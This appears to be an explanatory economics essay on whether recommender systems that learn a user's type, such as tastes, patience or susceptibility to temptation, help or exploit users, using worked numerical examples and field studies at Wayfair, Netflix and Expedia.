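# Does learning a user's type make recommendations exploitative? How dynamic personalisation changes user welfare

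## How recommenders learn a user's type, and when using it is exploitative

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops, streaming services, news sites and social networks use these systems to choose, for example, which products to suggest, which song to play next or which videos to put in a feed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of the content people consume.

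A recommender system infers what a user is like from many observations of their behaviour, such as whether they watch a video to the end or scroll past it after two seconds, and adjusts what it shows them. In economics, a user's *type* means the lasting features that the platform does not know at first, such as tastes, patience, beliefs, self-control and willingness to pay.

Whether users gain from this is in dispute. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay and push recommendations among the features that could foster compulsive use. But most users would find a feed boring if it weren't tailored to their tastes.

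Economists and computer scientists give roughly four answers to whether learning a user's type makes recommendations exploitative. Some hold that it mostly improves the match between people and items. Others accept this but argue that a platform paid for engagement (measured use, such as minutes, clicks or items viewed) keeps the gains for itself. A third group worries that platforms learn where users make mistakes and profit from them. A fourth doubts that behaviour reveals what people want at all, even to a platform that tries to serve them. These groups often use the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

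### A platform, a user and a run of recommendations

In the standard model, the platform does not know a new user's type, but it does know how common each type is in the population. These frequencies are its starting estimate, or *prior*. In each round, the platform shows an item and the user clicks, watches, buys or ignores it. The platform uses this response, the *feedback*, to revise its estimate before the next round.

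In working systems, the estimate of a user's type is usually a list of numbers. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the method that became dominant during the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings that opened in 2006. The system gives each user a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers and each item a list of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get the item's score for that user. The items with the highest scores appear first in the feed. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, although one of them may turn out to track a preference for comedy over drama. Current systems mostly produce the lists with neural networks but still compare users and items in this way. They learn from purchases, viewing time and searches, because most platforms collect these rather than explicit ratings. The user's list therefore predicts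 what they will respond to, which may not be what benefits them.

Theorists limit the number of possible types to a handful, which makes the learning simple enough to follow by hand. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two types of user and two categories of content. We will call the users enthusiasts and sceptics, and the categories the odd genre and the safe genre. Enthusiasts like an item from the odd genre 95% of the time, and sceptics 10% of the time. For the safe genre, the figures are 79% and 81%. Half of all users are enthusiasts, so the platform starts with a belief of 0.5 that a given user is one.

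Suppose it shows an item from the odd genre and the user likes it. Bayes' rule tells the platform to multiply its old belief in each type by the chance that this type would have responded as the user did, and then to rescale so that the beliefs add up to one:

- enthusiast: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
- sceptic: 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05
- new belief that the user is an enthusiast: 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.05) ≈ 0.905

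One like has moved the belief from 50% to about 90%, and a second would move it to 99%. A like for the safe genre only moves the belief from 50% to 49.4%, because both types like that genre at nearly the same rate. The platform learns about a user from their response to an item only to the extent that different types respond to it differently. This matters later because the items that best separate the types are not always items that anyone would want to see.

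### Static, myopic and forward-looking recommendation

A *static* policy does not respond to the individual user's past behaviour, though it may still be based on good information about users in general and may treat countries or age groups differently. The randomised trial in *Personalized Recommendations in EdTech* (2022) used a static policy as its control, choosing stories for a typical user, and compared it with a personalised system that responded to each user's own tastes. The users who gained most from personalisation were those who had mainly read unpopular stories, as one would expect, since stories chosen for a typical user suit them poorly.

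The alternative is *dynamic personalisation*, in which the platform updates its estimate of the user's type from feedback and changes its recommendations accordingly. A *myopic* algorithm learns from each response but always picks the item that looks best now. A *forward-looking* algorithm sometimes shows a less promising item to learn more about the user's type. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) sorts recommenders the same way and compares the myopic and forward-looking kinds in a bandit model, a standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs.

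In the example of the enthusiasts and sceptics, the best policy gets more than twice as many likes as a myopic one. Keinan and Ben-Porat assume that a user stays until the first dislike, then leaves for good. At the start, a random user has an 80% chance of liking the safe genre and a 52.5% chance of liking the odd one, so a myopic algorithm shows the safe genre. A like for that genre carries almost no information about the user's type, so the algorithm keeps showing it until the user leaves, after 4.01 likes on average. The best policy shows the odd genre throughout and gets an average of 9.55 likes.

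It does better overall despite an early loss. Nearly all sceptics leave at once, which loses about four likes per sceptic, but enthusiasts stay for 19 likes on average, compared with fewer than four under the myopic policy. The two policies differ only in their first recommendation. After one like, the odd genre has an 87% chance of pleasing the user, against 79% for the safe one, so even a myopic algorithm would continue with it. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that in examples of this kind the myopic policy can fall short by an arbitrarily large factor.

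Sceptics give 4.26 likes each under the myopic policy but only 0.11 under the policy with the best average. That best policy improves service for the other type by making it worse for sceptics. This happens even though the platform in this model has no interest of its own, since its reward is the number of likes users give.

It is hard to say how many real platforms look ahead in this way. Cao and colleagues cite work at YouTube on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a long-run reward. De Pasquale and colleagues (2026) judge that such methods are still largely experimental and not yet widely used in production. Platforms ordinarily rank items by predicted response, which is myopic in the sense used here, although a platform that constantly runs tests on its users gathers some of the information that a forward-looking one would.

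### What a type may contain

The numbers in a user's profile do not come labelled, and it matters a great deal what they happen to capture.

Learning a user's type is benign when the type is a taste. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) gives a simple model in which a minority of users want one item and the majority want another. A user's welfare is 1 if they get the item they want and 0 otherwise, and the platform is benevolent. If the minority is 20% of users, a platform with no information about individuals serves everyone the majority's item, and average welfare is 0.8. With perfect information, average welfare is 1, and the entire gain goes to the minority. If the platform has only a noisy reading of each user, it should switch to the minority's item only when the reading is at least four times as likely to come from a minority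 user as from a majority user, because majority users are four times as common. Minority users who send weak signals therefore still get the wrong item, even though the platform is benevolent. Better information about taste helps these users, and it gives the platform no way to use anyone's preference against them.

A platform's knowledge of users' beliefs is more ambiguous, because it can be used to help or harm them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study products that differ in "glossiness", their word for whatever makes a product look better than it is. Users learn a product's true quality slowly, while the platform learns from its data which products are glossy. It can then steer users away from products that would disappoint them, or keep selling them such products for as long as those products look better than they are.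 *A model of behavioral manipulation*, Brookings' plain-language account of the same research, explains that a single informational advantage makes both possible.

Patience works in a similar way. If a platform knows that someone will tolerate a few poor suggestions, it can experiment now and serve them better later. It can also put the pleasant part of an experience first and the harm afterwards for someone it knows heavily discounts the future. Banchio and colleagues describe social media similarly: it lifts mood immediately but briefly, while isolation or damage to mental health builds up gradually, so a person with a strong bias towards the present will largely ignore the harm when deciding.

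Weakness of will is the feature that causes most concern. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user really gets out of the item, and temptation is its pull in the moment. The user picks whichever available option has the highest score, where

score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

and λ, a number between 0 and 1, differs from person to person. Someone with a λ near 1 chooses what is good for them. Someone with a low λ goes for whatever pulls hardest. A platform that has learned a user's λ could help them around their weakness, and Anwar and colleagues design a recommender that tries to. It could equally aim at the weakness.

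Learning a user's willingness to pay creates a risk of exploitation through the price, even when the recommended item is right for them. Suppose half of all users value a film at 10 euros and half at 6. A seller who cannot tell them apart does best to charge everyone 6, since a price of 10 would bring in only 5 euros per user on average. Users who value the film at 10 euros then keep 4 euros of value each. Economists call this benefit, which users keep because the seller does not know their type, an *information rent*. Once the seller knows each user's type, it charges 10 and 6, and the rent disappears even though everyone sees the same film as before. Bergemann and Bonatti (2024), in *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, find a related tension in a market where a platform sells targeted advertising. The platform's data help match consumers and products efficiently but also strengthen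 its bargaining position.

A single piece of behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who watches videos for three hours may love the subject, be unable to stop, or wrongly expect the next clip to be better than the last. A system that only predicts viewing time does not need to distinguish between these explanations.

### Welfare, the outside option and the user-optimal policy

*User welfare* means how well off the recommendations leave the user, counting the harms the user overlooks at the time. If people choose consistently in their own interest, the modeller can infer their welfare from their choices. For everyone else, the modeller has to decide whose judgement counts. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) splits each user into an impulsive and a reflective self, and uses the reflective self's judgement. Banchio and colleagues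 measure naive users' welfare by the utility they actually receive, not the utility they expected. Both approaches are reasonable, but click data cannot settle which judgement should count.

Engagement is different from user welfare. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) includes a simple version of this difference, in which the platform gains from a click on any recommendation, while the user's payoff depends on the item and may be negative. Engagement and welfare can rise together when every click benefits the user, but they diverge when people click on items they would have been better off without.

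The *outside option* is what the user gets by leaving the platform or never using it. Many models, including that of Banchio and colleagues, set its value at zero, so negative welfare means the user would be better off without the platform. In practice, the value varies by person and by time. Anwar and colleagues contrast a user who would otherwise spend the evening on something of little value with a student who ought to be revising for an exam. Recommending a fairly good and fairly gripping film helps the first user, but the recommender helps the student most by showing nothing tempting, or nothing at all.

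In principle, users are protected by their outside option, which is what they could get by leaving, because a platform that offers them less will lose them. This protection depends on users understanding what they are getting. A *naive* user, who misjudges their own future behaviour or does not see how the platform uses what it knows about them, may stay for years even though they would be better off leaving.

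The *user-optimal policy* is the one the user would choose if they knew everything the platform knows, and no more. The platform may not yet know what the user likes, so this policy can include some experimenting. For example, a listener who doesn't know whether they like jazz may well want to hear some. The definition also assumes that the user chooses calmly, before the first video starts, and with their welfare in mind.

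### Exploitative policies and harmful learning

People who complain that personalised feeds exploit users often make two claims at once, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the platform uses its knowledge of users against them. The second is that users would be better off if the platform did not have that knowledge.

Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which need not leave them worse off than before. The entry recounts a case from John Locke in which anchors normally sell for 100 pounds and a seller demands 5,000 from the captain of a ship in distress. Although the captain may be very glad to have the anchor, Locke thought the price unjust because the seller based it on what he knew of this buyer's need instead of charging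 the going rate. Locke's objection is close to a complaint about learning a user's type.

Unfairness is hard to calculate, so the definitions below replace it with comparisons that a model can supply.

We call a policy *exploitative* if it uses what the platform has learned about a user to earn more while leaving that user worse off than under the user-optimal policy.

Learning is *harmful* here if it leaves the user worse off than static recommendation by the same platform would. In that comparison, the platform has the same aims but doesn't know the user's type. If it aims to increase viewing time, it may still treat users badly. It would just treat them all the same way, whereas an informed platform would tailor the bad treatment to each user.

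### Steady and tempted users

An example with invented numbers separates the two ideas. A platform has two items and shows each user one of them. Every user watches the useful item for 1 minute and gets a welfare of 1. *Tempted* users watch the bait item for 3 minutes and get a welfare of −1, while *steady* users skip it, watching for 0 minutes and getting a welfare of 0. The platform maximises minutes watched. The outside option, leaving the platform, gives a welfare of 0, but nobody leaves. The tempted users are therefore naive, because they keep watching bait when they would be better off leaving.

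Anwar and colleagues' formula can produce these two kinds of user. Suppose the bait has an enrichment of −1 and a temptation of 1, the useful item has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 0, and doing something else has 0 for both. A user who puts a weight of 0.8 on enrichment and 0.2 on temptation gives the bait a score of −0.6 and skips it. A user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives it a score of 0.4 and watches it. Both watch the useful item. The two users want the same things for themselves and differ only in how well they stick to them.

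The user-optimal policy shows everyone the useful item, which gives an average welfare of 1. The platform's policy depends on what it knows and on how many users are tempted.

| Share tempted | Platform's knowledge | Steady users see | Tempted users see | Minutes per user | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Shares only (static) | Useful | Useful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | Each user's type | Useful | Bait | 1.4 | 0.6 |
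| 50% | Shares only (static) | Bait | Bait | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | Each user's type | Useful | Bait | 2.0 | 0.0 |

When 20% of users are tempted by bait, showing it to everyone would yield only 0.6 minutes per user, so a platform that cannot tell users apart shows everyone the useful item. This is the best outcome for users, even though the platform does not optimise for their welfare. Once the platform knows users' types, it shows bait to the tempted users, and average welfare falls from 1 to 0.6. When 50% are tempted, showing bait to everyone yields 1.5 minutes per user, which is more than the useful item yields, even though half the users ignore the bait. A platform that cannot tell users apart now shows everyone bait, and average welfare is −0.5. If it knows their types, it shows the steady users the useful item instead, and average welfare rises to 0.

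The informed policy is exploitative towards tempted users in both cases. The platform uses what it knows about them to get 3 minutes instead of the 1 it would have got from the useful item, and their welfare is −1 when it could have been 1. But learning is harmful only when 20% of users are tempted. In the other case, it raises average welfare and leaves tempted users exactly as badly off as they were under the static policy.

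The static policy switches when the tempted share, p, reaches one third, because 3 minutes times p then equals 1 minute. Learning lowers average welfare by 2p below that threshold and raises it by 1 − p above it. If the share rises from just under a third to just over, the effect of learning jumps from a loss of about two thirds to a gain of about two thirds, although the mix of users has barely changed. Whether personalisation is good or bad for users on average therefore depends on what the platform would have shown otherwise, which nobody can observe by studying the personalised feed alone.

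In this example, learning never makes tempted users better off or steady users worse off. Average welfare is enough to judge learning only for someone willing to trade one group's welfare against the other's.

A rule that forbade the platform to learn users' types would raise average welfare by 0.4 when 20% of users are tempted, but lower it by 0.5 when half are. A rule that made the platform pursue welfare instead of minutes would bring the average to 1 in both cases. Only limiting what the platform aims for, rather than what data it can use, is sure to end the exploitation.

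The published model closest to the example is by Banchio and colleagues. It has rational users, who see the harm in harmful content, and naive users, who do not. A monopoly platform chooses how much of its feed to fill with harmful but engaging material. Its two sensible options are to keep everybody by holding the harmful share at the level where rational users are just willing to stay, or to fill the feed with harmful material, losing the rational users but getting as many minutes as possible from the rest. It does the latter when there are enough naive users, which is the same switch that occurs at a third in the example.

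Unlike the platform in the example, theirs can finely adjust the share of harmful material, so it leaves rational users with nothing beyond their outside option. Banchio and colleagues note that a platform could apply its rule separately to groups with different observable features. If it could sort users perfectly into naive and rational, naive users would get the maximum of harmful material, and rational users would get just enough good material to stay, for a welfare of zero. Sorting would help nobody. It would make naive users worse off if they are few, and if they are many it would leave everyone's welfare unchanged, since the rational users who now join would gain no more than they had by staying away. The steady users in the example benefit from learning only because the useful item comes in one fixed form that the platform cannot dilute. Whether anyone benefits from a platform's knowledge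 therefore depends largely on how finely it can adjust what it offers to its less gullible users.

### What it costs to find out

So far we have assumed that the platform already knows users' types. In practice it has to learn them, and users bear some of the resulting losses. In a ten-round version of the example, we assume that showing the bait once reveals a user's type, because steady users skip it and tempted users watch it. Showing the useful item reveals nothing, since everyone watches it for one minute.

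When 20% of users are tempted, a platform that opens with bait earns 0.6 minutes per user in the first round and 1.4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13.2. Showing the useful item throughout would earn 10. Opening with bait instead reduces total welfare per user from 10 to 5.2. When 50% are tempted, the platform earns 1.5 minutes per user in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 19.5. Showing bait throughout would earn 15, and welfare would be −5 rather than −0.5.

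When half of the users are tempted, bait looks best from the start, so a myopic algorithm shows it and learns everyone's type as a side effect. When only 20% are tempted, the useful item looks best at first, and showing it reveals nothing about users' types, so the myopic algorithm keeps showing it for all ten rounds. This is the same as the static policy and causes no harm. Only a forward-looking algorithm finds the tempted minority, by giving up 0.4 minutes per user in the first round to gain an extra 0.4 in each later round.

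The longer the platform expects to keep its users, the smaller the minority of tempted users worth looking for. Over N rounds, the platform gains by opening with bait whenever the tempted share exceeds 1 ÷ (2N + 1). This threshold is one third for a single round, 1 in 21 for ten rounds and 1 in 201 for a hundred. If 1% of users are tempted and there are a hundred rounds, the search gains the platform about one extra minute per user on top of a hundred, and it lowers average user welfare by about three units out of a hundred. The tempted 1% bear roughly two of those three units. Everyone else bears the rest, because they each get one round of bait they did not want.

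That thin layer is harm without exploitation. In the population where 20% of users are tempted, a steady user ends up with a welfare of 9, compared with 10 under the static policy. The loss comes from the first-round test, because from the second round on the platform uses what it has learned about the user entirely in their favour.

A platform that isn't trying to exploit anyone can also harm users in this way. Keinan and Ben-Porat's sceptics are one example. *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?* (2024) examines another, in which the platform's objective matches user utility perfectly and the harm arises because users react to some items more often than others. Someone may share a controversial post they agree with but read a good educational one without reacting. An algorithm that learns from reactions therefore gets more evidence about the controversial post,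 whatever each is worth to the reader, and this difference can affect what users see later.

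## The view that learning a user's type helps the user

If a platform and its users gain from the same recommendations, its users should on average gain from anything it learns about them. A shop might meet this condition if it makes most of its money from satisfied customers who come back. Field studies at the furniture retailer Wayfair and at Netflix mostly fit the view that learning helps users. Some users can still be worse off while the platform learns, as the sceptics were in Keinan and Ben-Porat's example.

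### The aligned-interests argument

Suppose a platform earns a fixed amount per user plus a fixed share of the welfare that the user gets from the recommended item. The argument then takes four steps:

1. A platform that knows nothing about individuals shows everyone the item with the highest average welfare. This is its static policy.
2. After observing some behaviour, it can still show everyone that same item. Information adds options and takes none away.
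3. If it shows some users a different item, it does so because it expects to earn more from them.
4. Its earnings rise in step with welfare, so it must also expect those users to be better off.

In symbols, let u(a, t) be the welfare that a user of type t gets from item a, let a₀ be the item in the static policy, and let s be what the platform has seen a user do. The platform now picks the item a(s) with the highest expected welfare for users who behaved that way. It could have picked a₀, so for every s

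E[u(a(s), t) | s] ≥ E[u(a₀, t) | s]

Averaged over every s, users do at least as well as before. The platform's best policy is then also the best one for users, so its learning neither harms nor exploits them.

This guarantee holds on average, so a comedy fan who happens to watch two documentaries may get a worse feed than under the static policy. The guarantee is weaker when the platform has to experiment to learn, because it then covers the average over all users at the start, but not each type separately.

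The argument also doesn't establish how large the benefit is. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) models users who are unsure how much they will like an item, but who learn something about similar items from each one they try. Recommendations raise these users' welfare, but by less when trying one item reveals a lot about similar ones, because users can then find items they like on their own.

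Users who trust a recommender too much can also slow its learning. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) studies a recommender that has the same aims as its users and tells each user which of two options it estimates to be better. Since the advice is usually good, most users follow it blindly, so their choices give the recommender no evidence of its mistakes. Each user loses only a little, but the total loss becomes large over time. The recommender learns much faster if it can also tell users when it is unsure, because they then choose for themselves and their choices reveal in which direction its estimate is wrong.

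### What has to be true

The argument requires the interests of the platform and the user to align more closely than it first appears. Suppose a safe item gives every user a welfare of 4 and earns the platform 1. A riskier item gives users who love it a welfare of 6 and earns the platform 3, but gives everyone else 0 and earns the platform nothing. The platform earns more whenever the user is better off. But the risky item is better on average for the platform once the chance that the user will love it exceeds one third, and for the user only once that chance exceeds two thirds.

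If the platform starts with a belief of 30%, it shows the safe item. If the user's behaviour then raises this belief to 50%, the platform switches to the risky item, and the user's expected welfare falls from 4 to 3. A platform that makes most of its money from a few devoted users could be in this position.

Most critics doubt that the interests of platforms and users agree even this far. Some argue that engagement-seeking platforms keep the gains from learning, because a platform may earn more from an item that is worse for the user, like the bait in the example of steady and tempted users. Others worry that platforms profit from users' mistakes, which also requires the platform to earn more when the user does worse.

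The platform and the user must also be equally patient. A platform that expects to stay in business for decades values information more than a user who may leave tomorrow, so it may experiment more than users would choose. In Janssen and Mauring's *Dual Learning* (2025), for example, a monopoly platform first experiments with its rankings and later lists only products that early consumers bought.

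The platform must also measure welfare correctly, though it observes only behaviour. If it uses clicks as a stand-in for welfare, the fourth step shows only that users will click more. Critics who doubt that behaviour reveals what people want base their objection on this problem, which can affect even a platform that intends to help its users.

Finally, the argument takes tastes as given. If tastes drift on their own, old data become less useful, and a sensible platform gives them less weight. The problem is harder if the recommendations themselves change people's tastes. A service that shows someone crime series for a year may have found that they like the genre, or it may have caused them to like it. If it caused them to like it, there is no fixed u with which to compare the two policies. None of the three opposing views depends on this problem, although it would strengthen the doubt about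 what behaviour reveals.

### Personalised rankings in a furniture shop

Real shops only partly share their customers' interests, so whether customers still gain from what the shop learns is an empirical question. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) used data from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in an order tailored to them, while others all saw the same bestseller ranking. The tailored order led people to search and buy more.

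More purchases would not by themselves show that shoppers gained, so Donnelly and his co-authors estimated a model of how people search. They used it to calculate consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond what they pay. They also inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. They found that the retailer put some weight on profit, but that personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially.

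The retailer's learning therefore left shoppers better off than the bestseller ranking, which is a static policy. Because the retailer gave weight to profit, a ranking designed only for shoppers would probably have helped them more. If so, the retailer's learning policy was exploitative in the sense used here but not harmful.

A shop can pursue profit and still help its customers because a good ranking makes them more likely to buy something. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, shows that some products gain more than others from a higher place on the list, and that rankings that account for these differences can raise both revenue and consumer welfare. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers may also want to serve consumers well in order to keep them.

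Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm*, summarise the experiment as showing that some personalisation improves outcomes for everyone involved, but Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe the gains as unevenly distributed.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) gives a clearer idea of who benefits most. It reports a two-year experiment with 9 million Wayfair customers, which also compared personalised rankings with bestseller rankings. A customer who had clicked on blue dining chairs would see blue chairs at the top on their next visit if they were in the personalised group, and the usual bestsellers if they were not.

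Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each person's browsing, roughly what remains when the Safari browser deletes its records. The algorithm's predictions became nearly 50% less accurate. In their simulation of how shoppers would respond, average consumer welfare fell from 25 to 18 dollars. Shoppers who care most about price and find searching hardest lost the most, because they gave up sooner or settled for something worse. This implies that the same kind of shopper gains the most from what the retailer knows.

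Regulators have worried that a shop will use its data to push high-margin products. Buyers in the personalised group chose items that cost 0.5% more on average, but Wayfair's profit from these buyers was not significantly higher. Its overall profit rose by 1.5%, which Korganbekova and Zuber attribute to repeat purchases. They conclude that the platform's incentives are aligned with those of its customers.

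The two studies support each other less than they would if they came from different retailers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) identifies Donnelly's retailer as Wayfair, the same retailer as in the other study.

Recommending products that suit customers may still leave them worse off if sellers respond by raising prices. Kaye (2025) studied hotel bookings using data from Expedia, a travel company. Personalised recommendations would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue if prices stayed fixed, but would lower it by 5% of booking revenue instead once hotels adjusted their prices. Guests who see hotels that suit them are less tempted by a cheaper one, so each hotel can charge more.

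Korganbekova and Zuber leave this price response out of their simulation, arguing that sellers cannot tell which sales came from personalisation. But a seller can charge more when its customers become less sensitive to price, even if it does not know why they did. In theoretical work, Garcia Pires and colleagues find that recommendations lower prices for mature, mass-market products and raise them for new, niche ones. Better matching therefore benefits users most clearly where they pay nothing extra for each item.

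### What targeting adds at Netflix

Netflix is such a case, since subscribers can watch as much as they like for a fixed fee. Zielnicki and his co-authors used the viewing records of about 2 million American users over 35 days in early 2025, when about 7,000 titles were available, to find out how much of this viewing would have happened without the recommendations.

In their model, each user watches one title a day or none. A title's appeal to a user is

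appeal = match with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + random element

The match comes from the user's and the title's lists of numbers, as described earlier. The bonus depends on the title and its position on the homepage. Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn, so people with similar viewing histories see different titles. Differences in what they then watch reveal the size of the bonus.

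Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a separate experiment. For five weeks, Netflix showed certain kinds of title more often to eight groups of about a million users each. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with how they actually switched.

According to the model, showing everybody the most popular titles would reduce engagement by 12%. Engagement means the chance that a user watches something on a given day. Going back to matrix factorisation, the kind of personalisation that Netflix used ten years earlier, would reduce engagement by 4%, and random recommendations would reduce it by 16%. A list of popular titles therefore closes only a quarter of the gap between random recommendations and the current system.

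The study also separates targeting from mere exposure. It compares how likely people are to watch a title when Netflix has chosen to recommend it to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. The difference has three parts:

- **Selection (51.3%):** Netflix recommends the title to people who were already more likely to watch it.
- **Exposure (6.8%):** a recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch.
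- **Targeting (41.9%):** a recommendation has a larger effect on the people Netflix chooses than on an average user.

Suppose an average user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title without a recommendation. Exposure roughly triples this, to 3 in 1,000. Given these shares, the users Netflix chooses would have about a 16 in 1,000 chance without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. More than half of their viewing of this title would have happened anyway, but the recommendation adds 14 in 1,000 to their chance of watching, compared with only 2 in 1,000 for an average user.

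Part of this contrast arises because the model gives every user the same bonus for a given title and place on the page, and in this kind of model the same bonus has a larger effect on users who are already fairly likely to watch. The experiment with eight groups supports the model's predictions about switching between titles, but it does not directly test the split between exposure and targeting.

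Moderately popular titles gain most from targeting, because a sizeable group of people would enjoy each one but might never find it. Almost everyone likes the biggest hits, so it matters little who sees them, and the most obscure titles may appeal to too few people for Netflix to target them well. One would expect this pattern if learning mainly improves the match between people and items.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which followed more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment directly tests what happens when a platform gets better at inferring tastes.

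People with the improved recommender watched for 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more different titles. Their viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards those of middling popularity, in line with the earlier model, and viewing of the least popular half hardly changed. The effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine improvements to an already very good system.

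Users also found more titles that they seemed to like. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. But the share of played titles that met this viewing threshold fell slightly, as did the share that received a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improved recommender led people to try some titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were worse matches on average.

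### Does more viewing or buying mean more welfare?

The main objection to this view, which applies to the Netflix results, is that people can consume more without being better off. An extra hour of television replaces an hour of something else, and neither study measures the value of what it replaced. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about users' welfare because recommendations can increase viewing in several ways, and these have different implications for welfare.

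Uğurel and Yabe make the objection more general. People's choices reflect temptation and habit as well as their interests, so a system that learns from choices may reproduce their mistakes. They add that "behavioral similarity is not welfare similarity", since two people who visit the same places may feel differently about the journey. If someone followed a recommendation to a popular restaurant across town, sat in traffic and wished they had gone to a nearby café, a system that counts visits would still record a success.

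The best reply is evidence of what people do after they receive their purchases. In Wayfair's experiment, shoppers who bought an item that the algorithm had moved up the list for them were 10% less likely to return it. The personalised group returned other purchases at about the normal rate, so its overall return rate fell by less than 10%. Customers in this group were also 2% to 4% more likely to buy again in the same category, over periods ranging from 30 to 500 days. Korganbekova and Zuber explain that people often try one or two dining chairs before buying the rest, so a second order suggests that they liked the first.

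A laboratory-style experiment can avoid the problem by fixing in advance what each item is worth to each participant. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran such an experiment online and measured welfare by participants' earnings. When everyone had the same tastes, product ratings raised earnings. When tastes differed, ratings averaged over everyone left mean earnings unchanged and favoured whichever type of consumer the early ratings suited. Ratings filtered by type, or recommendations from an algorithm, restored the benefit. Here knowing people's types made better matching possible, and better matching clearly raised welfare. But the participants wanted to earn money and had no reason to feel tempted by the wrong product.

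This reply works best for products such as chairs, which people can judge at home and return after the impulse to buy has passed. Users cannot return the time they spend on a video feed. Coming back the next day is not good evidence that they were satisfied either, because they may be giving in to the same temptation again, as the tempted users who kept watching bait did.

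## The view that engagement-seeking platforms take the gains from learning

Even users with perfect self-control may gain nothing from what a platform knows about them. Suppose someone opens a feed to find out which of two phones to buy, and the platform earns advertising money for as long as they keep looking. The user wants the answer at once and will leave if it takes too long. A platform that knows how much the answer is worth to this user can delay it until it is barely worth the wait.

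Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, work out the best way for a platform to maximize engagement. In their model, the user resists temptation, understands how the feed works and can leave at any moment. The platform controls what information appears and when. It also knows the user's preferences perfectly, so the model describes a platform that has finished learning the user's type.

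### What the user and the platform want

The user starts out unsure about some fact and revises their belief as information comes in. When they leave, they make a decision, and better information leads to better decisions on average. Time on the platform has a constant cost, because the user could be doing something else. The user decides when to leave by maximising the expected value of

value of deciding with what they now know − κ × time spent

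where κ (kappa) is the cost of one unit of time.

The platform maximises engagement, which Hébert and Zhong define as how much the user learns about whatever earns the platform money. If G measures the user's knowledge of those things, the platform maximises the expected value of

G(belief on leaving) − G(belief on arrival)

In the simplest case, everything the user learns counts equally, as it might if the platform showed advertisements in proportion to its content.

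The user can take in information only at a limited rate. Hébert and Zhong measure information by how much it reduces the user's uncertainty, so becoming 90% sure takes longer than becoming 70% sure. In the simplest case, this limit means the platform maximises how much the user learns by maximising the time they spend learning.

Hébert and Zhong give an example in which the user chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so a blind guess is worth 0 on average. Time costs 2 per unit, and we will call the unit an hour. At the rate they assume, it takes the user about 42 minutes on average to become certain. Solving the example gives these figures:

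| | User controls the feed | Platform controls the feed |
|---|---|---|
| How sure the user is on leaving | 73% | 92% |
| Average time spent | 7 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Average value of the decision | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Average cost of the time | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Net gain to the user | 0.24 | 0 |

The platform's user leaves better informed and makes the right choice more often. But the extra certainty takes more time than it is worth, and the user ends up no better off than if they had guessed.

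### Rare but decisive signals

The platform achieves this through what Hébert and Zhong call *dilution*, mixing rare, highly informative items into a stream that is otherwise uninformative about the user's question. In the example, the user has roughly a 4% chance each minute of seeing an item that makes them 92% sure. Until then, they remain at their initial 50%.

The user's choice is therefore the same at every moment. Someone who has already waited 40 minutes still expects to wait another 25, and the answer is still just worth that wait. The zero in the table is an average. Users who get the answer early come out ahead, but about 37% wait longer than the average of 25 minutes and would have done better to guess and leave.

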